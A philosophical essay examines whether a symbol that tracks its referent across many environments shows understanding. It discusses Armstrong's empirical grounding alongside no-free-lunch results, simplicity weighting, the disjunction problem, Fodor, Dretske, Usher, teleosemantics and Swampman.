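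All five will detect a naive burglar. A slightly cleverer one can avoid the door alarm by using a window, and an earthquake can set it off with nobody there. A burglar has to spray the camera's lens with infrared-blocking paint to get past it, though a bear might also trigger it. The guard is much harder to fool. Armstrong thinks it is probably easier to make the guard see someone who isn't there than miss someone who is, and that a clever opponent might confuse or overwhelm the guard. The resourceful person has all the guard's abilities and can add alarms, cameras and crowds of onlookers. The robot stays accurate even against intelligent opponents.

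Each detector works in a much larger set of environments than the one before, but none of these sets contains the previous one. If a burglar sprays the camera and then walks in through the door, the door alarm detects them but the camera doesn't. Someone disguised as a table might fool the guard, but the camera would pick up their body heat. A trick that exploits the resourceful person's personality might not work on the guard.

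Giving the better detectors access to the worse ones doesn't solve this. Suppose the guard can hear the door alarm and learns to ignore it on windy nights. The guard is right more often than the alarm, but may miss a burglar who comes through the door on a windy night, whom the alarm would catch. A detector can improve on another only by sometimes overruling it, and each time it does, there is some possible environment in which the other was right.

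### Why nothing tracks everywhere

Armstrong holds that even the robot must fail in some environments, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which are machine learning results about the limits of any general method of prediction. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two of these theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. In the first, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples when all possible yes-or-no problems are weighted equally. In the second, every learner has some problem on which it will probably do badly while another learner gets everything right. Armstrong needs something like the second, since he claims that the four simpler detectors are right in some environments where the robot is wrong.

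Both theorems are about learning from examples, but a more direct argument fits the greenhouse better. An environment that controls everything the robot senses could run a copy of the robot's program on a planned series of sensations, then put a person in the greenhouse if the verdict is "empty" and leave it empty otherwise. The robot would be wrong every time. The environment could also open the door whenever it put someone inside, so that the door alarm was always right. A computer program could run this environment because, as Armstrong points out, the robot is computable, so a program can reproduce its behaviour.

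So if E contains every possible environment, no symbol tracks its referent throughout E. Armstrong must therefore mean tracking across a narrower set of environments when he refers to reliable tracking. Otherwise, his claim that tracking implies understanding would be true only because nothing ever tracked, and we could learn nothing from it about meteorologists.

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* widens the set of environments in stages, from a laboratory to ordinary conditions, then to conditions with a rather dim opponent trying to mislead the agents, and then to ones with a very intelligent opponent. At that last stage, Armstrong expects a motivated human's estimate of the temperature to stop correlating with the actual temperature, while a superintelligent robot's estimate still does. He asks whether this would show that people don't understand temperature, and answers "Perhaps".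 But he adds that a person with the right information might be able to correct the estimate, whereas no information would help the thermostat.

This distinction is sensible, but the correlation within E does not capture it. The person and the thermostat may score equally badly against the intelligent opponent, but only the person could recover. An observer can include this difference in the definition by adding environments in which somebody explains the trick, because only the person will do well in them.

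Sometimes an agent fails only because x itself has no definite value. If a burglar has one leg through the greenhouse window, it may be unclear whether there is a human in the greenhouse. Armstrong thinks the word "natural" is similarly ambiguous in all but a narrow range of cases. He recommends checking that x is unambiguous in an unusual environment before concluding that an agent doesn't understand it there.

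### How to weigh environments

Since the sets are not nested, Armstrong needs another way to say that the robot tracks more widely than the door alarm. He proposes giving each environment a probability and comparing the total probability of the environments in which each detector works. An observer picks a sensible computer language, gives more weight to environments with short descriptions in that language, and then updates on the world being roughly as we believe it to be. Armstrong says he would bet that the total then rises at every step from the door alarm to the robot.

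Equal weights would make all five detectors equally good. Three nights have eight possible histories, from "empty, empty, empty" to "occupied, occupied, occupied". Whatever verdict a detector gives for a particular night, it is right in exactly four of the eight. If all the histories are equally likely whatever the detectors sense, the robot will do no better than a coin toss. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a general version of this in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* and show that it holds because, under equal weights, the cases already seen carry no information about the rest. Someone who has seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years would have to think a green one just as likely tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind such theorems "misguided", because it rules out any structure in the world to exploit.

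Weighting environments by simplicity restores some structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones is simple because a short program can print it, while the record of a million coin tosses will probably need a program about a million bits long. In the basic version of this weighting, each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that contains a copy of the robot's program and works against the robot needs a very long description. If that description is even 1,000 bits longer than the one for an environment with ordinary burglars, the environment's weight is smaller by a factor of 2^1,000. The robot still fails there, but the failure hardly affects its total.

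Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm does better than chance with weights of this kind. But they call the result "extremely weak" and note that some unequal weightings still favour no algorithm over any other.

Someone could also object that a preference for simplicity is like a broken thermometer that always shows the same number. It would favour simple environments however complicated the world was, so by Armstrong's own measure it carries zero bits of information about the world. The best answer is empirical. Fewer than one in a thousand random strings can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image collections and data tables, and could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random. Networks designed for images also learned from tables of data, such as airline delays,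 after the researchers reshaped the tables into images. This is good evidence that the problems people work on share a lot of structure, but it is little help in estimating how common a specific circumstance is, such as burglars carrying infrared-blocking paint.

The choice of language is a harder problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) points out that one can always design a degenerate language in which a favoured object has the description "0" and all its rivals have extremely long ones. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions, so anyone using it would start out nearly certain that fairies exist. In theory, switching languages changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, but a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million,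 which could easily decide a comparison between two burglar alarms.

Pruss argues that we can't start with the language that describes nature most accurately, because finding that language is one of the main purposes of inquiry. He proposes using a language that suits human beings as communicators. He accepts that this choice is anthropocentric, and defends it by saying that human nature may require some trust in itself, and that the existence of a good God who loves the truth would vindicate this trust. Armstrong asks only for a "sensible" language, and does not defend the choice.

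His second step, updating on what we already believe, probably matters more. It removes the fairies, whatever language the observer started with, but it also makes the result depend on the observer's beliefs. Suppose that in 90 per cent of break-ins both the door alarm and the heat camera work, in 9 per cent the burglar uses a window, and in 1 per cent the burglar sprays the lens and uses the door. The camera then works in 99 per cent of break-ins and the door alarm in 91 per cent. If the local burglars learn about the camera, those last two percentages may swap, which would make the door alarm the better detector by the same margin even though neither device has changed. Two observers with different information about the burglars could therefore rank the devices differently while agreeing about how each one works.

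The ranking of the two ends of Armstrong's ladder depends much less on how environments are weighted. An observer could rank the door alarm above the robot only by giving most of the weight to environments designed to make the robot fail, and nobody has a reason to do that. The weighting therefore supports comparisons between very unequal detectors, such as a thermometer and a meteorologist, but does not settle comparisons between similar ones.

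In practice, an observer can test a detector in only a few environments, and those few can be misleading. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, each of the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 is labeled with its first digit. A learner who picks the simplest rule that fits, and who sees only the first eight numbers, will conclude that the label is always 0 and be wrong about the other eight. With a random selection, the learner will very likely find the right rule. Similarly, an observer who tests the door alarm only on calm nights, with burglars who use the door, will conclude that it always works. Choosing test environments at random would avoid this mistake, but it would seldom include the rare situations that a determined burglar would choose.

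### Grounded for an interpreter

By 2020 Armstrong wanted to avoid relying on x as a feature of the world. An agent can use the symbol "human being" even though physics has no exact definition of one, and other agents can interpret the symbol if they understand roughly what the first agent means by it. He therefore compared an agent A's symbol with an interpreter B's symbol.

Suppose that B has a symbol for the number of people in a room and is trying to interpret a symbol of A's. B has had some history, h, of inputs and outputs. For B, A's symbol is perfectly grounded if B has a symbol of its own such that, for every number n and every possible history h,

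P(A's symbol = n, according to B, given h) = P(B's symbol = n, according to B, given h)

This condition is weak for a single history. If B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the room is empty, B need only think there is a 70 per cent chance that A's symbol stands at zero, and B could think so even if A were guessing. Requiring the condition to hold for "every possible history" makes it strong. If B learns that A's symbol stands at two, B must become certain that there are two people in the room, so B always adopts A's estimate. If B instead looks into the room and counts three people, B must become certain that A's symbol stands at three, even if A is abroad and cannot see the room.

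Armstrong himself says this is far too strong for most purposes, because people normally trust each other's estimates only in some circumstances. He describes working out which circumstances those are as a messy empirical process.

An advantage of the new version is that B, like the observer who took fear and disgust for a symbol for "cold", can predict well while being wrong about how A works inside. Outsiders often are wrong about this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues that even a preference for simple explanations does not let an observer separate what an agent wants from how it plans. The 2020 definition requires only that B have a reliable estimate of A's symbol.

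The disadvantage is that A and B may share their mistakes. Two copies of the alarm that scored 0.15 bits, both wired to the same door, would predict each other perfectly. They would share 0.88 bits, all the information in either alarm's state, but each would still carry only 0.15 bits about intruders. An interpreter who relied on one alarm would judge the other excellent, even though both would miss every burglar who used the window. The 2020 version therefore supports an inference from tracking to understanding only if the interpreter's own symbols reliably track the world.

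### Symbols grounded in other symbols

In 2021 Armstrong generalised the definition again, so that one set of features is grounded in another if the first can serve as symbols in some sense and the two are highly correlated across a large set of environments. The second set can be features of the world or symbols. For example, if the viewer of the television forecast keeps a diary, its entries can be grounded in the viewer's picture of the weather, with the diary at the end of a chain that starts with the weather.

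A chain of reliable links can still lose much of the information it carries. Suppose that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and that each link agrees with the one before it 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. After one link, 0.92 bits of information about the rain remain, after two links 0.86, and after ten only 0.56. Someone who wants to know whether the diary tracks the weather therefore has to compare the two directly, because checking that each link is reliable is not enough.

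Armstrong applies this version to Searle's robot and supposes that the man inside privately calls the Chinese symbol for a hamburger "Red sword". He considers the Chinese symbol well grounded in hamburgers for the whole system, because it appears whether the system sees a hamburger, smells one or works out from other clues that one is there. A simple image classifier's label "hamburger" would be grounded only in pictures of hamburgers in the right format.

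The man's term "Red sword" correlates with the Chinese symbol, and so with hamburgers, but Armstrong considers it only weakly grounded in them. When the man mentions "Red sword" to a friend outside, no hamburger is involved, and if someone broke into the room with an actual red sword, the term would fit the sword. Armstrong can therefore attribute the man's ignorance to this correlation failing in a wider set of environments.

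His explanation depends on counting environments that may never occur. If the man works in the room his whole life and nobody breaks in, "Red sword" will match hamburgers exactly as often as the Chinese symbol does, and he will still have no idea what a hamburger is.

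## Which referent a correlated symbol has, and when it is wrong

The Chinese symbol in Searle's robot appears when a hamburger is in front of the camera, when a certain pattern of light enters the lens, and when a certain signal travels down the cable behind it. The symbol correlates with all of these, so an observer cannot determine from correlation alone which of them it stands for. Armstrong needs to settle this before he can argue from tracking to understanding, because using a symbol that stands for signals in a cable does not show any understanding of hamburgers.

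### Variables that always move together

Suppose someone trains a neural network to tell cats from dogs, but all the cats in the training pictures are black and all the dogs are white. The trainer may think the network classifies animals when it really classifies colours. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* argues that asking whether the network's output is a symbol for "cat" or for "black" has no real meaning within the training environment. Every cat there is black and every black thing is a cat, so Armstrong treats the two words as synonyms. Neither label fits better than the other until an observer widens the set of environments to include a black dog or a white cat.

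If half the training pictures show black cats and half show white dogs, a network output that separates the two groups perfectly carries 1 bit of information about whether the animal is a cat and 1 bit about whether it is black. If the observer then adds white cats and black dogs until all four kinds are equally common, an output that depends only on colour still carries 1 bit about whether the animal is black, but none about whether it is a cat.

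Armstrong is right about what the observer can learn from the training pictures, but the network may already favour one label. When training ends, its internal settings determine how it would classify a black dog, even if nobody ever shows it one. Two networks could agree on every training picture but classify a black dog differently. The wider set of environments reveals this existing difference.

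Some variables stay correlated no matter how many environments are included. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in a rabbit's life". Any environment that contains a rabbit also contains the other two, and anyone who points at one points at all three. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first need to know which local word means "same". Quine argued that the linguist could adjust the translation of such words to fit any of the three meanings.

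The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar difficulty about triangles. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so anything that responds to three-sided figures also responds to three-angled ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a reply. If having three sides and having three angles have exactly the same effects, they are arguably one property described in two ways, just as "Tony Blair" and "Cherie Blair's husband" are two ways to refer to one man. If their effects differ, a system could respond to one and not the other. This second case covers Fodor's other example, that every animal with a heart also has a kidney, because hearts and kidneys do different things.

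This reply works better for triangles than for rabbits, since a rabbit is not its left ear. Someone who only wants to know where the rabbits are can ignore the difference. To find out whether a speaker counts rabbits or rabbit parts, an observer has to look at how the speaker combines "gavagai" with other words. The ability to combine them is part of what Marconi calls inferential competence, and a correlation between the word and passing rabbits does not reveal it.

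### The current in the wire

In Armstrong's thermostat example, a thermometer sends a current along a wire, and the current sets the thermostat's internal state. If the thermometer is in the sun, the state stops matching the air temperature but still matches the current. If someone connects a different wire, the state follows the new current regardless of the temperature. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is not really measuring temperature, and that "measuring current is a much better description".

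He is content to say this about a thermostat, but every symbol in a person's head also lies at the end of a chain of causes. Light from a horse forms a pattern on the retina, which sends signals to the brain, which produce the thought of a horse. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove that on most simple measures of probability, the nearer cause always wins. Let S be the thermostat's "too cold" state, C the current that produces it, and T a cold room. They assume that each cause makes its effects more likely, and that once an observer knows whether the current is on, the temperature tells them nothing more about the thermostat. It follows that

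P(S|T) − P(S) = [P(C|T) − P(C)] × [P(S|C) − P(S)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

The current isn't always on when the room is cold, so P(C|T) is less than 1, and the first bracket is smaller than the last one. The cold room therefore raises the probability of S by less than the current does. Suppose the current is on half the time overall and 95 per cent of the time when the room is cold, and the thermostat agrees with the current 99 per cent of the time. Its "too cold" state then occurs 99 per cent of the time when the current is on, but only 94.1 per cent when the room is cold.

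The best reply is that a meteorologist does not depend on any one wire, so across many environments their estimate matches the temperature better than it matches any single instrument. The philosopher Fred Dretske made a similar suggestion about certain bacteria that live on the ocean floor and do best without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is, but one could also call it a correct response to a magnet.

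Giving the bacteria a second detector, such as one for light, would not settle what their state represents, because the state would then match "magnetic pull or dim light". In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature can represent the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearby signals fits its state. Barry Loewer objected that creatures stop learning when they die, so every creature's list is eventually complete. The objection is correct, but it would be very strange for a meteorologist's "20 degrees" to stand for a list of every signal that ever led that meteorologist to say it.

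### The waterfall

In *Finding the variables*, Armstrong returns to the guard who looks into a greenhouse for intruders, and observes that one can always find a strange referent that matches the guard's verdict better than the presence of an intruder does. One way is to build the guard's mistakes into the definition, by counting mannequins as intruders and leaving out intruders disguised as tables. Another is to use something unrelated to the greenhouse, such as a nearby waterfall. An observer writes down the exact state of the water each time the guard reports an intruder, and keeps a second list for the times when the guard reports nobody. The guard's verdict then correlates perfectly with which list the waterfall's state is on. The argument, which Armstrong credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that anyone allowed to use definitions of unlimited complexity can ground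 any symbol in anything that varies enough.

Armstrong therefore requires that the referent x be simple to define, and that its definition make sense to someone who knows nothing about the symbol X. The waterfall fails both tests. The lists need an entry for every verdict, and the observer could not have written them without consulting the guard. The observer also can't use them to predict the next verdict, because the water will almost certainly be in a state that is on neither list. Armstrong allows some exceptions to the rule against consulting X. For example, an observer studying someone's symbol for swans might try both "swan" and "white swan" as the referent, to find out whether that person counts black ones.

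These rules exclude the waterfall, but they still allow some unwanted referents, such as "the current in this wire" and "something that looks like a horse". Both descriptions are simple and make sense without mentioning the thermostat's state.

Armstrong also warns that his method is for "investigation, not optimisation". An observer should begin with a symbol and a referent chosen for some other reason, and then measure how well they match. Adjusting either one to improve the match makes success too easy, since an observer can construct a well-matched variable inside an agent as well as outside it. The warning is sensible, but it limits correlation to testing a proposed referent, such as temperature. Correlation doesn't settle what a symbol stands for if nobody has proposed a referent, yet a person's thoughts are supposed to be about things whether or not anyone is studying them.

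### Horses, and cows on dark nights

The simplest way to do without a proposer is to say a symbol stands for whatever causes it. Suppose a traveller has a mental symbol for horses, and cows on dark nights sometimes cause it too. This should count as mistaking a cow for a horse. But on this account the symbol stands for both horses and cows on dark nights, so the traveller was right. Every apparent mistake becomes a correct use. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the symbol ends up meaning "horse or cow on a dark night".

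The problem also arises without a mistake. A saddle may make the traveller think of a horse, though the traveller does not believe the saddle is one. A theory of reference therefore has to exclude saddles, as well as cows, from what the traveller's symbol for horses refers to.

It matters whether a symbol can be wrong, because calling it accurate is informative only if it could have been inaccurate. Armstrong treats errors as the evidence that somebody lacks understanding. He can do so because he decides in advance that the referent is horses, but his measure may be higher for a different referent. Suppose the traveller sees 500 horses, 480 cows in daylight and 20 cows on dark nights, and the symbol responds to 475 of the horses, 12 of the dark-night cows and no other animals. The symbol carries 0.77 bits of information about whether the animal is a horse, and 0.82 bits about whether it is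 a horse or a cow on a dark night.

One could accept this result and deny that such symbols are ever wrong. *Conceptual Flux* proposes that when people seem to discover a mistake, they are really replacing one concept with another. On that view, a traveller who walks closer and says "Oh, it's a cow" has stopped using a concept that covered cows seen on dark nights and started using one that doesn't. This is hard to believe, since the traveller would say that the earlier thought was false, and probably walked closer to find out whether it was.

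Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a symbol stands for anything with which it is positively correlated, it can stand for horses and still sometimes occur falsely, when no horse is present. This is true, but it leaves too many referents, and we need a reason to choose horses. The traveller's symbol responds to 48.7 per cent of all the animals, 95 per cent of horses and 60 per cent of dark-night cows, so it is positively correlated with horses, with dark-night cows, and with the two taken together.

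### Dretske's learning period

In 1981 Dretske proposed a strict standard for when a signal carries information. A signal carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is exactly 1 given the signal and certain background conditions, and would have been lower without the signal. A doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if it rings only when someone is there. In Dretske's example, if people began making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began ringing them, the bell would no longer carry that information.

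If a symbol had to meet this standard every time it occurred, it could never be false. Dretske therefore applied the standard only to a learning period. Suppose the traveller learned the symbol in daylight from a teacher who corrected every mistake, until only horses set it off. The learning period fixes what the symbol stands for, so the traveller is wrong when a cow sets it off years later.

However, a cow on a dark night would also have triggered the symbol during the lessons if one had turned up. Whenever the probability of a horse was 1, the probability of "a horse or a cow on a dark night" was also 1. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, say that the original difficulties seem to reappear within the learning period, and this example supports them. The lessons favour horses only if we consider what the teacher was trying to teach, but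 Dretske wanted to explain reference without relying on anyone's intentions.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He held that cows set off the horse-symbol only because horses do, and not the other way round. If the traveller carried a lantern, cows would stop setting off the symbol but horses would continue to. If the traveller stopped using the symbol for horses, cows on dark nights would stop setting it off too, since they did so only by being mistaken for horses. On this theory, the symbol stands for the cause on which its other causes depend, which here is horses. The theory also excludes saddles, which bring the symbol to mind only because the traveller already uses it for horses.

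This gives the right answer, but it uses more than correlation. A record of a thousand sightings shows how often each kind of animal set off the symbol, but not which of these links would survive without the other. To find that out, an observer has to change the conditions, for example by giving the traveller a lantern.

It is less clear that Fodor can exclude "something that looks like a horse" as the symbol's referent. Horses and cows on dark nights both set off the symbol by looking like horses, so if that look had no effect, neither animal would set it off by sight. A traveller who could also recognise horses by their neighing or hoofprints would depend less on the look, so Fodor's theory, like the reply about the meteorologist, works better for people who have many ways to detect what a symbol refers to.

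Fodor also has to say whose reactions count, since someone with a head injury might think of horses for no reason. He refers to an "intact" perceiver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this presumably means someone whose senses and brain are working properly, so Fodor needs an account of what "working properly" means.

### The strongest dependence

Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith tried to solve the problem with statistics alone. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Usher proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, regardless of what caused it on a particular occasion. Artiga and Sebastián express his theory as two conditions. A symbol R stands for S if S is more likely than anything else to set off R, and if S is more probable given R than given any other symbol. Eliasmith similarly holds that a neural state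 refers to the causally related events on which it depends most across all stimulus conditions. Usher bases his conditions on the mutual information between one particular symbol and one particular kind of thing, whereas the measure in Armstrong's definition averages over all symbols and all kinds of thing.

The change alters the result in the traveller's case. The symbol responds to 95 per cent of horses and 60 per cent of cows on dark nights. Together, that is 487 of 520 animals, or 93.7 per cent. "Horse" has a higher rate than "horse or cow on a dark night" because the rate for a mixture always lies between the rates for its parts. The symbol therefore stands for horses, and is false the 12 times a cow sets it off.

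But this result depends on the symbol responding to a larger share of horses than of cows on dark nights. If it responded to 60 per cent of horses and 90 per cent of dark-night cows, Usher's first condition would favour the cows as the referent, and the traveller would be wrong to apply the symbol to a horse. The condition also seems to favour "a horse ten yards away at noon" over "horse", since nearby horses in good light are the easiest to recognise.

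Artiga and Sebastián describe a more realistic case. The dronefly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, and predators that avoid bees avoid droneflies too. If a predator's warning state responds to droneflies at least as reliably as to bees, it cannot stand for bees under Usher's first condition. But if it stood for droneflies, we could not explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal. This is a strong objection. They add that, on such theories, killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. This second objection is less convincing against Usher's first condition, which compares how reliably each insect triggers the state, regardless of how common the insects are.

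These theories also face the problem of the wire. The brain's fusiform face area responds to faces, but its activity probably depends even more closely on earlier stages of visual processing, which nobody thinks it represents. Eliasmith excludes as referents any part of the brain's computation that leads to the symbol. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this rule still allows light and things that merely look like faces as referents, and that it rules out real cases of one brain state representing another. They also argue that Usher's second condition allows each thing only one symbol. If the traveller has one symbol triggered by seeing a horse and another triggered by hearing one, and sight is slightly better evidence, the second symbol cannot stand for horses.

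Roche and Sober looked for a purely probabilistic theory that could handle both the causal chain and the disjunction problem. They tested eight simple theories and 240 combinations of them, checking whether any probabilities would let each one give the right answer. Some handled the disjunction problem and others the causal chain, but none handled both. Using correlation coefficients or averaged mutual information didn't help. They eventually found a theory that passed by comparing the squares of probabilities, but they had no reason to square them. That theory also fails when horses and cows both make the symbol more likely, as they do for the traveller. Roche and Sober see this as a reason to keep looking, but until someone finds a better theory, it is also a reason to think that reference depends on something besides probabilities.

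### What the symbol is for

Many philosophers think that a symbol's function determines what it stands for. A heart thumps as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and pass on their hearts. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantics explains false symbols in the same way. It holds that a symbol stands for what it was selected, trained or optimised to reflect, even when it fails to reflect it. Dretske moved towards this view in 1986, when he proposed that a symbol represents what it has the function of indicating.

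Ruth Millikan looks at whatever uses the symbol, which she calls its consumer. When something small and dark moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a state that makes it shoot out its tongue. This helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so Millikan says the state stands for frog food, and a frog that snaps at a small, dark, inedible object has misrepresented it. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes correct use as following the precedent of those past successes. The successes need not have been common. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive, and the splash can stand for danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as diving helped when the danger was real.

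The traveller did not inherit a horse-symbol, but many supporters of teleosemantics count learning as a kind of selection. Suppose the traveller uses the symbol to decide which animals to saddle, and this habit was rewarded when the animal was a horse but not when it was a cow. The match with horses explains why the traveller kept using the symbol, so the symbol is false when a cow triggers it. This holds even if the symbol responds to more of the cows than of the horses, the case that was a counterexample to Usher's theory. Millikan can also explain the predator case, since the predator never benefited from avoiding droneflies.

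It is less certain that she can exclude the light and the pattern on the retina, which were also present every time a frog caught its dinner. Karen Neander answers that the visual system was selected to respond to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. But Neander denies that the frog's visual state stands for food. The frog's eyes can't detect nourishment, and evolution could not have selected them for a sensitivity they never had, so she says the state stands for something small, dark and moving. The same reasoning suggests that the traveller's visual state stands for a horse-like shape. The state may then be correct on a dark night, and the mistake comes only when the traveller concludes that the shape is a horse.

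Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines function with correlation. On his account, evolution or learning has led a system to produce certain results reliably, and a symbol stands for the thing it correlates with when that correlation directly explains how the system produces those results. The traveller's symbol correlates with horses, with horse-like shapes and with "horse or cow on a dark night", but the correlation with horses best explains how the traveller gets home, so the symbol stands for horses.

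Function does not always single out one referent. The trainer of the cat network rewarded it equally for matching "cat" and for matching "black", so training alone favours neither. Neander's approach would favour "black" if the network can detect only colour. Appealing to the trainer's intentions would favour "cat", but then the output would have only derived meaning. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that neither informational nor teleosemantic theories give mental representations content as precise as we think they have. Bergman thinks that some imprecision is acceptable in teleosemantics, because a state with several candidate referents still excludes nearly everything else. That seems reasonable for frogs but is harder to accept for the traveller, who can tell us that the symbol means horses.

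### Maps and territories

In *Teleosemantics!*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that mutual information between a map and its territory is symmetric, yet only the map is *about* anything. He says this is because someone has optimised the map to fit the territory. Altering the territory could also improve the fit, but a mapmaker changes only the map. In Demski's account of teleosemantics, a symbol means what it "has been optimized to accurately reflect".

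Demski's definition gives the relation between symbol and referent a direction, which correlation lacks. Under this definition, the greenhouse alarm is a symbol for the intruder, and not the other way round, because somebody adjusted the alarm to match intruders.

Demski also argues against the idea that a map is about whatever it fits best. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London may have a detailed picture of their surroundings that is entirely wrong. A defender of best fit could say that years of accurate beliefs about London outweigh one afternoon of mistaken ones, but Demski doubts that they always must. And if someone writes a love letter across a map, the letter worsens the overall fit without changing what the rest of the map is about.

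Lies are a harder case for him, because a liar does not optimise a statement to be accurate. He answers that a whole community works to keep its words matched to things. Someone who says "wire" to mean a hose will be corrected, and we can say that this speaker means a hose even though the word "wire" doesn't mean one. The same goes for a traveller who calls cows horses.

### Swampman

If a symbol gets its referent from its history, a symbol without a history has no referent. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp colliding by chance to form an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks, talks and recognises horses exactly as Davidson would. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped his brain, so on a strictly historical theory none of his states is about anything, and he isn't wrong if he takes a cow for a horse on a dark night.

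Many people find this absurd. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics, like the theory that water is H2O, concerns the world as it is and doesn't have to fit every imaginable case. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that produces a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we might call it broken. Dretske thought we should revise our intuitions about Swampman in the same way. That is harder if consciousness depends only on the brain's present state. Swampman would then have the same experiences as Davidson, and it would seem to him that he was looking at a horse, which sounds like a state that is about something. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that a statistical theory has an advantage here, because it needs no functions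 and comes closer to what people intuitively believe about such duplicates.

In 2025 Demski said that his version of teleosemantics could count Swampman's thoughts as meaningful, because the best explanation of them is that they are optimised to match the world. He compared this to explaining a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. James Diacoumis objected that Swampman had not undergone any optimisation. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski replied that Swampman is optimised structurally but not historically. Something is historically optimised if a process such as evolution or training shaped it, and structurally optimised if it has the kind of structure that such a process produces.

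Demski regards the choice between structure and history as fairly open, since each has a drawback. If structure is enough, then when drifting gas somewhere in the universe briefly formed the shape "1+1=2", the shape meant something. If history is necessary, Swampman begins with no meaningful thoughts, though Demski suggests that he would soon acquire some as his brain corrected its picture of the swamp. Diacoumis proposed a way to count Swampman's states as meaningful but not the gas. Swampman's visual system produces states that his other systems use to guide what he does, while no system produces the shape in the gas for another to use. Diacoumis admitted that without a history it may be unclear which use fixes the referent.

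Swampman also bears on Armstrong's claim. His symbols would track horses as reliably as Davidson's do, whether an observer tested him in sunlight, in fog or on dark nights, so they would be empirically grounded from the start. If the historical theory is right, they would have no referents, and Swampman could not understand what they refer to. That would refute the claim that tracking entails understanding. But because nobody will ever meet a Swampman, it would hardly affect the claim that tracking is good evidence of understanding.

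### From reference to understanding

People install thermostats to keep rooms comfortable, and a thermostat's state helps with this only when it matches the air temperature. The state therefore stands for the air temperature, and it is wrong when the thermostat is in sunlight. This description is better than Armstrong's, that the thermostat correctly measures a current, because his leaves out what people use the thermostat for.

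A thermostat gets its purpose from people, so Searle would say that its state has only derived meaning. The meaning of a frog's state doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation. The state correlates with food, it guides the frog's tongue, and the frog's ancestors survived because of that correlation, so the state has a referent and can be wrong about it. But on most of the accounts in Marconi, Brandom and Searle, this is far from enough for understanding. The frog can't draw conclusions about food from other information or give reasons for what it eats, and whether it is conscious of anything is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleological theories usually try to explain how a state can be about something at all, not how anyone grasps or understands a meaning.

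The frog also makes no use of the difference between food and small, dark, moving things, though its state is wrong when it responds to one that isn't food. The traveller knows that a cow can look like a horse in the dark, and can fetch a lantern to check.

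## Why wide tracking seems to require a model of causes

The traveller fetches a lantern because darkness hides the differences between cows and horses, and light reveals them. Armstrong relies on causal knowledge of this kind, such as knowing what sunlight does to a thermometer, when he moves from tracking to understanding. He makes the argument in a few sentences, but it has four premises:

1. The agent's symbol tracks its referent across a wide set of environments, many of which interfere with it.
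2. The symbol can do this only if the agent compensates for the interference.
3. The agent can compensate only by using a causal model that links the referent to other things.
4. Using such a model amounts to understanding what the symbol means.

Searle would reject the last premise whatever anyone discovered about the other three, because it concerns what understanding is. Those three concern how a system could track something, so examples and theorems can count for or against them.

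### What a few tests can show

Suppose twenty things can interfere with a thermometer, and each is either present or absent, which gives 2^20 combinations, or about a million. An observer who tests an agent on 300 of them covers only about 0.03 per cent, but can still learn a lot by choosing them at random. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of the combinations would pass all 300 tests only about 5 per cent of the time, and one that fails in 10 per cent would almost never pass them all. The agent can't prepare by memorising the 300 answers, because it doesn't know which combinations will come up.

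As with the burglar alarms, this supports a claim about how often the agent fails, not about which conditions it fails in. For example, an agent might fail whenever seven particular disturbances occur together. That happens in only 8,192 of the combinations, or 0.8 per cent, so the agent would have about a one in ten chance of passing all 300 tests. The tests also cover only the twenty disturbances on the observer's list. We would expect the meteorologist to cope with others, such as a thermometer painted black, but mainly because we think they know how thermometers work. This assumes the causal model that the argument is meant to establish. To avoid arguing in a circle, the observer should claim only that the agent tracks temperature across the disturbances on the list.

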